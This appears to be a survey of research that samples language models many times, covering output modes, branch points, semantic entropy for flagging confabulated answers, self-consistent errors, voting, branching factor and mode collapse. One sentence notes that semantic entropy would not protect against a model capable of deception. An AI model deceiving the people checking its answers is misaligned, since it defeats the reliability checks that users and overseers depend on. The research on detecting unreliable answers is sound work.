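# Studying a language model through many sampled runs: stable output modes, instability and branch points

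## What many runs of one model can be used to measure

A large language model writes a text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different texts, and each run is one draw from a probability distribution over texts. To study this distribution, researchers collect an *ensemble*, a set of runs of one model under stated conditions, and treat it as a sample. From it they can estimate which outputs the model settles into, where in a text the runs diverge, and which small disturbances change where a run ends. Most of this work needs only the sampled text, sometimes with the probabilities and the ability to restart the model from a chosen beginning, so people can do it without access to the model's internals.

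Part of the practice of sampling one model many times comes from writing tools. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described language models as generators of branching possibilities. According to *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, the same idea led to Loom, an interface built by the writer janus that produces several continuations of a prompt and lets the user choose which to extend. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, later proposed that researchers study such models as complex systems, starting from regularities in the output. Unlike experiments on most natural systems, these are ones anyone can store and repeat.

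### From next tokens to whole texts

The pieces are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explain the usual way of making them, byte-pair encoding, with a tiny alphabet. In the string abcababc, the most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol d gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. Applied to large amounts of internet text, the procedure turns about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, and most common words become single tokens. Spaces and punctuation can be tokens too, so two runs can diverge at a comma.

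Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program converts these scores into probabilities using a setting called *temperature*. In the standard rule, given in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 two tokens, A and B, have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 0.5 the program squares both and rescales them to sum to one, which gives A about 0.69. At T = 2 it takes square roots instead, and A drops to about 0.55. As T approaches zero, A's probability approaches one, and this limit is called greedy decoding.

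A second common setting, *top-p* or nucleus sampling, removes improbable tokens before the draw. Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and p = 0.9, it keeps the first three tokens, and their probabilities become about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The older top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens, whereas top-p keeps more when the probability is spread over many tokens, typically between one and a thousand.

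Reports of an ensemble need to include these sampling settings, because they change the distribution that the runs come from. Truncation matters most for rare outcomes. If every token sequence that gives some answer includes a token that top-p removes, the answer has probability zero, and sampling more runs will not produce it.

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability that the text then stops. If a text opens with a token of probability 0.6, continues with one of probability 0.5 and then ends with probability 0.9, the whole text has probability 0.27. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, define a language model as a probability distribution over strings. However, *Formal Aspects of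 Language Modeling* (2023) notes that the probabilities of finite texts computed from next-token probabilities may add up to less than one, because some of the probability can go to texts that never end. In practice a length limit cuts such runs off, and anyone counting outcomes has to decide how to classify the unfinished runs.

Nobody can list the distribution. With ten thousand tokens there are already 10^40 possible texts of ten tokens. Hence the sampling.

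### Turning texts into outcomes

Two long answers to the same question hardly ever match word for word, so before counting outcomes, a researcher has to choose a rule that assigns each text to one, such as its final answer, topic or decision. This rule is the *outcome map*, and the share of runs it assigns to each outcome is the *outcome distribution*. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) use a simple map for multiple-choice questions. A second language model extracts the final answer from each text, and the map converts it into a row of numbers, with a one in that answer's position and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the rows gives the outcome distribution. For open-ended writing, they note that the map can instead return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and can be used to compute its similarity to other texts.

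Every later number depends on the choice of map. When a model is asked to name a city, a map that compares exact strings counts "Paris" and "Paris, France" as different outcomes, while a map to continents puts Paris and Rome together. The same runs therefore show more variety under the first map than under the second. A language model used as the map also misreads some answers, and these errors look just like rare outcomes.

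The choice of which text to cluster can substantially change a published figure. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps, inserted foreign text along the way, and grouped the results into clusters by their embeddings. Kaplanski then measured how often a run jumped to a new cluster and was still there at the end. Clustering on the last 4,000 characters of the conversation gave a rate that levelled off near 16%, while clustering on the final reply alone gave a rate that rose to 27% at the largest insertion tested. Both measurements are valid, but the longer window averages over several replies, which dilutes a change that appears only in the last one.

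### Independent repeats of a prompt

Ensembles come in three designs: independent repeats of a prompt, resampling from a point inside a text, and feeding outputs back as input. In the simplest design, independent repeats, the researcher sends the same prompt many times, starting from scratch each time, and counts the outcomes. This reveals *output modes*, which are groups of similar outputs that each make up a large share of the runs.

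In a toy model, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. X is the answer in 95% of runs that start with A, but only 10% of those that start with B. The overall share of X is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61, so X is the main output mode. A researcher who does not know these probabilities can estimate the 0.61 by counting how many sampled runs answer X.

Re and colleagues give the general formula for the variance of such an average. For a yes-or-no outcome with true share s, the variance over n independent runs is s(1 − s)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true share.

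| Independent runs | Standard error of the 0.61 estimate | Approximate 95% range | Upper bound for an outcome never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.089 | 0.44 to 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.034 | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.003 |

Thirty runs are too few to tell reliably whether a model produces X more than half the time. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

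With more than two outcomes, the counts follow a multinomial distribution. Each share has the same standard error as above, but the shares are negatively correlated because each run counts toward only one outcome. If two answers hold 30% and 25% of 200 runs, the standard error of the gap between them is about 5 percentage points, as large as the gap itself, so these runs don't establish which answer the model gives more often.

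The last column of the table comes from the "rule of three". An outcome with probability p is absent from all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the same bound for a side effect that no patient in a trial showed. The rule is useful for checking claims that a language model "never" does something, because 200 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 67.

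Both calculations assume that the runs are independent draws from the prompt. A thousand continuations of one sampled opening do not meet this assumption. In the toy model, the resulting estimate for X would be near 0.95 or near 0.10, depending on which first token was sampled, and never near 0.61.

### Resampling from inside a text

Those lopsided continuations show how much the first token affects the outcome, even though they are useless for estimating the overall share of X. A researcher can fix the first token as A, have the model write the rest many times, and then do the same with B. X takes 95% of the runs in one case and 10% in the other. The first token is therefore a *branch point*, where the choice of the next token or sentence sharply changes the outcome distribution. (Bigelow and colleagues call a single token like this a forking token.) To find branch points in a real text,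 researchers usually generate one *base path* and then resample from successive positions along it.

Repeated runs can miss this structure. A second model could always open the same way and pick X with probability 0.61 at the last word. Counting answers would give the same result for both models. In this toy case, a researcher could still recover the difference by sorting the saved texts by their first token. With real answers, though, hardly any two runs share their first fifty tokens, so the texts can't be grouped this way at later points.

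The probabilities of the final tokens do not help either. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that the current year is 2021 and then names Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state. The model assigns the name a probability near 100% because the preceding text nearly determines it, even though the choice of year was uncertain.

Resampling estimates the expected outcome given the text so far. In the toy model, this value starts at 0.61 and moves to 0.95 or 0.10 after the first token. The average of those two values, weighted by the probabilities of the two tokens, is 0.61. At every position in any text, the current value is likewise the weighted average of the possible next values. A token can therefore raise the chance of X only if some alternative would have lowered it. In a stretch of text where the value hardly moves whichever token the model draws, the wording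 may vary a great deal with little effect on the chance of X.

Large branch points take few runs to confirm. With 30 runs after A and 30 after B, the expected difference is 0.85 and its standard error is about 0.07. Small branch points take many more. If the share of X were around 0.6 on both sides and differed by 5 points, it would take about 770 runs per side for the difference to reach even two standard errors, and a study that checks hundreds of positions would need that many at each one. Such a study will also find some large differences by chance.

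Knowing the token probabilities reduces the number of runs needed for a given precision. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a researcher can start 18 runs with A and 12 with B, then weight the two results by 0.6 and 0.4. This lowers the standard error of the overall share from 0.089 to 0.046, compared with 30 runs in which the first token is sampled. Re and colleagues develop a related idea for whole texts. At each position, their method averages over the possible next tokens, using probabilities that the model computes anyway. The method cut the variance by a median of 36% when they estimated how often a detector would flag text as carrying a watermark (a hidden statistical signature).

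Resampling lets the researcher choose what goes into the text, which can create branch points that would never occur in an ordinary run. For example, forcing the word "coconut" into the first sentence of a story will change the rest. Bigelow and colleagues, who give this example, consider only alternatives that the model itself assigns a sufficiently high probability. Text that the model would plausibly have produced at that point is called *on-policy*.

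### Feeding outputs back as input

In the third design, the output of one step becomes part of the input to the next, under a rule the experimenter chooses. An append rule adds each output to a growing transcript, and a replace rule keeps only the newest output. Kaplanski stresses throughout that the loop's behaviour is a property of the model and the rule together.

Work on loops borrows vocabulary from dynamical systems. An *attractor* is a pattern that runs settle into from different starts and return to after small disturbances. A large output mode does not meet that definition. If 80% of repeats end in the same answer, the researcher knows how common the answer is, but not whether a disturbed run would return to it. Until someone tests that, the evidence supports at most the term "attractor-like".

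Repeated paraphrasing is an example of such a test. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The versions began to alternate, each one resembling the version two rounds earlier. Their score for this pattern is one minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so a perfect alternation scores 1. When they altered 5% of the text after every round, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonym replacements, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. The two-round pattern persisted at higher temperatures, with changing prompts, and when the paraphrasing alternated between different models.

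This is decent evidence that runs are pulled back towards the cycle. An ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68 on the same distance scale, while even the texts with swapped words stayed within 0.38 of the version two rounds before. But because the edits were made in every round, the experiment shows only that the cycle persists under constant disturbance, not how a run returns to it after a single disturbance.

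The word "attractor" is looser here than in physics, for two reasons. First, Farid points out that each new token lengthens the context, so the process can never strictly return to an earlier state. Only the recent text can recur, so whether a run has "returned" always depends on the outcome map used to judge it. Second, a metastable state holds a run for very long without being an attractor, and it can be mistaken for one if the run is stopped early. When Farid sampled GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, at a temperature of 0.55, one continuation fell into two repetition loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens and left both.

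The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting or intermediate texts from which runs end in it. Mapping a basin requires many different starting texts, so repeating a single prompt is not enough. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) starts each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, always takes the most probable next token given only the last two, and counts where the runs end. For some models, most runs reach the same endpoint. For others, the starts are spread over many small basins, or the runs cycle and wander. These patterns describe how a model continues a bare fragment and do not hold once the model has a proper prompt, so a map of basins is valid only for the conditions under which it was made.

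*Instability* is a large change in where a run goes after a small change in its input, its random draws or its arithmetic. All three designs can reveal it if the researcher compares disturbed runs with undisturbed ones and allows for how much undisturbed runs differ from each other. Two independent runs of the toy model disagree about X with probability 2 × 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.48. If a researcher changes a comma in the prompt and 48% of the new runs disagree with the original runs they are paired with, this is no evidence that the comma had an effect, because independent runs of the unchanged prompt would disagree just as often.

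Kaplanski calls this background rate the *stochastic floor* and measures it with paired controls, which are two runs of the same setup that differ only in their random draws. In the main setting, the pairs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting text raised this rate by at most about 32 points, to 67%.

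## Sorting repeated answers by meaning: semantic entropy

If a model gives a different answer each time it is asked the same factual question, no single answer deserves much trust. A researcher can therefore use independent repeats to flag answers that may be unreliable, as long as they can tell a different answer from a rewording of the same one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed sorting the answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the distribution over the resulting groups, which they called *semantic entropy*. In the terms of the previous section, the sorting is an outcome map and the entropy is a one-number summary of the outcome distribution.

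### From ten answers to one number

The procedure starts with several answers, usually ten, sampled separately from the same prompt. A program puts two answers in the same cluster if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. It checks this with the question attached, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris". Because the rule requires entailment in both directions, a precise answer and a vaguer one that it implies go into separate clusters.

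A second language model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small classifier. They labelled 300 answers by hand to check it, and it was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on the other. To save work, the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing cluster. Ten answers then take nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all differ. The shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This is true of meanings, but the classifier's errors can break the pattern, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers.

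The last step is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each cluster's share of the answers. It is zero when all the answers fall into one cluster, and it grows as they spread over more clusters. Suppose someone asks ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and the model never uses the same wording twice:

| Meaning of the answer | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (correct) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
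| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Some other protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The sum is 0.90 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Since e^0.90 is about 2.5, the answers are as spread out as they would be across about 2.5 equally common meanings. Counting the ten wordings as ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The result describes the prompt as a whole, and finding where in a text the answers diverge requires resampling.

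This version only counts answers, so it works with any model that returns text. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a second version that also uses token probabilities. The second version weights each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then divides each cluster's total weight by the sum of all the weights. If the six G12C answers have weights of 0.8 each, the three G12D answers 0.6 and the last one 0.4, the cluster totals are 4.8, 1.8 and 0.4. The shares become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.77.

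Averaging over tokens matters because a text's probability shrinks with its length. At 0.8 per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.33 and a fifteen-token answer only 0.035, even if they mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this averaging has little theoretical justification. In their tests, the version that uses probabilities and the version that only counts answers performed about equally well, so a researcher loses little by counting.

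The 2023 paper used a different formula. It averaged −ln p over the clusters, so a cluster with one answer counted as much as a cluster with six. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34, which is higher than the maximum possible entropy for three meanings, ln 3 (about 1.10). The *Nature* paper weights each cluster by its share.

### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect *confabulations*, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Five datasets supplied 400 test questions each, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and elementary maths problems. They left out the passages that some datasets include with the questions, because the models made too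 few mistakes to study when given the passages.

For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1, with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and used GPT-4 to grade it against the reference answer. They then tested whether semantic entropy could predict which of these best attempts were wrong.

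The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790, while entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the best one was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

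In earlier experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, answered trivia questions ten times each. Its ten answers had 1.9 distinct meanings on average for questions it got right and 3.9 for those it got wrong.

The *Nature* scores count every wrong answer, including consistent mistakes that the method cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues reasonably regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. But leaving out the supporting passages also made guessing more common than it would be in a system that looks things up.

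Longer texts must first be split into separate claims, because two accurate biographies of the same person may cover different facts. The team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 lesser-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times, giving 18 new answers per claim. The average entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The researchers traced most of the method's errors to questions that didn't target the claim well.

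### Newer models and the trouble with entailment

The models in the *Nature* study are long out of date, and a more recent test gave much weaker results. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested semantic entropy on six small open models, three of which can read images, with 20 samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.610. It was 0.577 on TriviaQA, where Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83, and no better than chance on WebQuestions.

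Hoche and colleagues blame the entailment judge. They gave a standard entailment classifier 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was 0.29, so the classifier tended to separate answers that agreed. General-purpose embeddings made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact.

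To fix this, they trained a small model to compare answers to the same question, treating two correct answers as equivalent and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. With the same samples and entropy formula, this judge raised the average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726 and the TriviaQA score from 0.577 to 0.840. It also cut comparison time from 1.18 seconds per question to 0.03. Much of the poor result therefore came from the sorting rather than the samples. The *Nature* study used a much more capable judge than the standard classifier, which may explain part of the gap between 0.790 and 0.610. However, training the new judge requires answers already marked right or wrong, which the original method did not need.

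Even a good judge has to decide how much detail counts as a difference. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and one just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program made two clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

*Kernel Language Entropy*, proposed in 2024, treats such cases as partial matches. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method replaces the clusters with a graph in which the link between two answers counts how many directions of entailment hold. Equivalent answers get a link of strength two, unrelated answers get zero, and the full date and the bare year get one. The uncertainty score is an entropy computed from a matrix that describes the whole graph. In the tests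 by Hoche and colleagues, two variants of this method scored about 0.68 with an off-the-shelf judge, so replacing clusters with graded links recovers some of the performance lost to the judge's errors.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which changes both the cost of a sample and what it reveals. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open ones, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. Most questions were multiple choice and the rest had numerical answers, so sorting by meaning was trivial. Instead of entropy they measured agreement, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. They compared it with the confidence that the model stated when asked for a number, and with the average of the two. The AUROC scores were:

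| Field | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Agreement is still informative, but it is a poor signal on its own, partly because two runs can only give an agreement of 50% or 100%, so many questions tie. Stated confidence breaks those ties, and two runs with both signals beat eight runs with either one. Long reasoning also seems to make agreement less informative. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort at matched token budgets, agreement was a much worse guide at high effort.

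The amount of computation also matters more here. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* study, Gal said the extra computation was worth it where reliability matters. That is easier to accept when an answer is one sentence than when a run can reach 60,000 tokens, the limit Del and colleagues set. For ordinary models, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the overhead of semantic entropy at five to ten times and describes *semantic entropy probes* as a way to reduce it. The probes estimate the entropy from a model's internal activations in a single pass, so they require access to those activations, which most sampling methods don't need.

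Agreement among answers can sometimes be read as a probability, so that a meaning shared by 70% of the answers to a question is right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this by sampling 50 answers per question in more than 650 evaluations. It was roughly true of *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, when they replied directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. They attribute this to the training objective. If a model put 70% of its probability on meanings that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such easy improvements. This argument applies only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token.

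Both conditions often fail in the systems people use. Models tuned further with human preferences or rewards were mostly overconfident, meaning their answers agreed more than their accuracy justified. Base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems, and can hardly predict their final answer at the start, were underconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes fixing this by training with a reward that makes agreement among a model's answers track their correctness.

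### The stable wrong answer

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, exactly like a model that is always right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such cases. For each question that a model got wrong with greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. (By the rule of three, 15 identical answers still allow a different one in up to about a fifth of runs.)

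Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when all the errors in the test were inconsistent, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were all self-consistent. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero. Correct answers can at best tie with them, which limits the AUROC to about 0.5.

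Tan and colleagues measured how common such errors are in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. So the larger models made fewer mistakes, but semantic entropy could catch a smaller share of them. If the trend extends to today's far stronger models, the method is becoming less useful for the answers people most want to rely on.

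Farquhar and colleagues argue that systematic errors have different causes from the errors semantic entropy detects and need separate methods. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier warned that the method does not protect against a model capable of deception.

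A second model can help detect consistent errors that more samples from the first model would only repeat. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. *CoE* (2026) uses such differences by comparing clusters across several models, since each model may have low entropy and still favour a different answer. Tan and colleagues instead trained a classifier on a second model's activations as it processed the first model's answer. Adding this evidence to a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's own activations raised the score on self-consistent errors in science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. Neither approach helps with a misconception that all the models share.

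### Meanings that ten answers miss

Ten answers seldom include every meaning a model might produce, so the number of clusters grows with the number of samples, and entropy computed from a small sample tends to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on five open models by comparing small samples with samples of 100 answers.

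Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. It uses the number of clusters that contain a single answer, because finding many species only once suggests that others remain unseen. In the sotorasib example, one answer in ten is alone in its cluster, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, and the estimated number of meanings is 3/0.9, or about 3.3. The standard ecological correction for entropy scales each cluster's share by the coverage and gives extra weight to rare clusters, which raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06.

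McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate of the number of meanings with a second one based on entailment scores. For every model and dataset, the result was closer to the 100-sample entropy than the plain count was. They also found that an estimate of the number of meanings, used alone, flagged wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. For this purpose, the number of different meanings the model might express seems to matter more than the exact share of each.

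The bias also makes entropies from studies with different sample sizes hard to compare. An entailment judge that wrongly separates equivalent answers raises the estimated entropy, while meanings missing from the sample lower it, so a plausible value may be the result of two errors cancelling out.

### Choosing an answer by vote

Researchers can also use the same ensemble to pick an answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency voting*. The model solves a problem several times with step-by-step reasoning, and a program then compares only the final answers and returns the most common one, which is G12C in the sotorasib example. The method improved on a single greedy answer for all four language models in the original tests.

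Voting helps when the right answer is the largest output mode, even if most runs get the problem wrong. If 40% of runs reach the right answer and the rest split evenly between two wrong ones, a vote over enough runs is almost always right. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern in base models that reasoned through grade-school maths problems, where the most common answer was nearly always correct, though often well short of unanimous. When the largest mode is a wrong answer, voting makes the error more frequent, so an error that appears in 60% of single runs will win almost every vote over enough runs.

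Semantic entropy measures how much the answers in a majority vote differ in meaning, and some researchers use it alongside the vote. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) has a model answer unlabelled questions several times and uses the majority answer as training data if the entropy is low. This filter removes many guesses, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently still passes, and the model then trains on it.

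## Counting and drawing the possible continuations

Semantic entropy sorts runs by how they end. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) introduced the *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step, to measure how much choice a model has along the way. They used it to compare base models with models that have gone through *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

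The branching factor is e raised to the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, where the average is over positions and texts. Suppose a model writes four tokens. The first is one of four equally likely tokens, the second is one of two, and the last two are certain. The entropies are 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0, which average 0.52, so the branching factor is e^0.52, or 1.68. Raising 1.68 to the fourth power gives about 8, the number of texts this model can write.

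Nobody can average over every text a real model might write, but a few long samples are enough to estimate the average because of the *asymptotic equipartition property*, a result from information theory. A token's *surprisal* is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In a long text, the average surprisal of the tokens the model drew is close to the average entropy of the distributions it drew them from.

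If a model always gives one token probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 at every step and the branching factor is 1.38. The likely token has a surprisal of 0.11 and the unlikely one 2.30, so an estimate of the branching factor from a single draw would be either 1.1 or 10. Over 20 tokens, the typical error in the average surprisal is 0.15, which gives estimates between about 1.19 and 1.60. Over 1,000 tokens, the error is 0.02 and the estimates fall between about 1.36 and 1.41.

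In real text each token depends on the earlier ones, but the errors still cancel. The expected surprisal of the next token equals the entropy of its distribution, whatever the model has written so far, so the deviations average zero and are uncorrelated. Yang, Li and Holtzman found the estimate steady enough after roughly 20 tokens, and they calculate the entropies exactly for shorter outputs.

However, a single long text shows only how many choices there were along its own route. A story that opens in a castle does not show how many choices a story set at sea would have offered, so the estimate has to average over several texts. Small samples give values that are too low, as with semantic entropy. For one Llama model, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew from 4 texts to 64, so the published branching factors are best read as lower bounds. Branching factors also depend on how a model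 splits words into tokens, so raw values from different model families are hard to compare.

### How far post-training narrows the choice

Yang, Li and Holtzman mainly tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. The tasks included continuing stories, writing news articles, answering exam questions and continuing strings of random tokens. Post-training lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. Near the start of a text the drop could be tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2.

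The branching factor also tends to fall as a text proceeds, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a run with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both kinds of model, so the decline seems to come from a model conditioning on its own output. Post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

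Even a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to 1.2^200, or about 7 × 10^15, equally likely texts over 200 tokens. The gap between base and post-trained models also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.6, with worked examples in the prompt, the branching factor on science and mathematics questions was 1.35 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.31 for the post-trained version.

Low branching makes accuracy less sensitive to those settings. The researchers raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and turned off top-p. Accuracy on these questions then fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base Llama 3 70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its post-trained version. The smaller post-trained Llama 3.1 8B fell more than the post-trained 70B, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

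Another of their results is harder to accept. They cut the outputs of a small reasoning model after 25 or 200 tokens, had the model write the rest again, and reported sharp drops in accuracy. They took this as evidence that branching late does harm. But if the cut texts are ordinary samples and the settings stay the same, the rewritten texts come from the same distribution as the originals, and average accuracy should not change. A drop suggests that the starting texts were selected in some way or that the settings differed.

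Yang, Li and Holtzman suspect that post-training mostly teaches a model to open with phrases such as "Sure", after which even a base model has few plausible continuations. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write most of a text, with the post-trained Llama 3 8B supplying one word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor fell, though more slowly on exam questions than on general instructions. A smaller model's words can evidently steer a large base model toward a narrow set of continuations that it could already produce. However, because the smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, the test does not isolate the effect of the opening words.

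### Mode collapse

Users noticed the narrowing before anyone measured it this way. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, who built Loom, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often giving each token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. janus called the pattern *mode collapse*, after a common failure of an older kind of generative model.

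Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it had moved far from the stock answer. janus also edited the stock answer partway through and let the model continue at temperature zero. After most small edits, and even after an odd claim about shadows, the text returned to the same closing thought, that each individual must decide. Eventually one edit broke the pattern. These are a few hand-picked examples, but they show runs returning after a single disturbance, which the paraphrasing experiment does not.

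janus at first attributed the collapse to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a learned model of human preferences. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that explanation, because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It found more collapse in this model than under RLHF, and some RLHF models whose outputs had higher entropy than those of base models. The behaviour janus described was real, but the proposed cause was wrong.

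In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, and measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of 16 outputs sampled per prompt. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers, removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the version trained to reason step by step, and later stages made little difference. In the version that answers directly, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers removed another 23%. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

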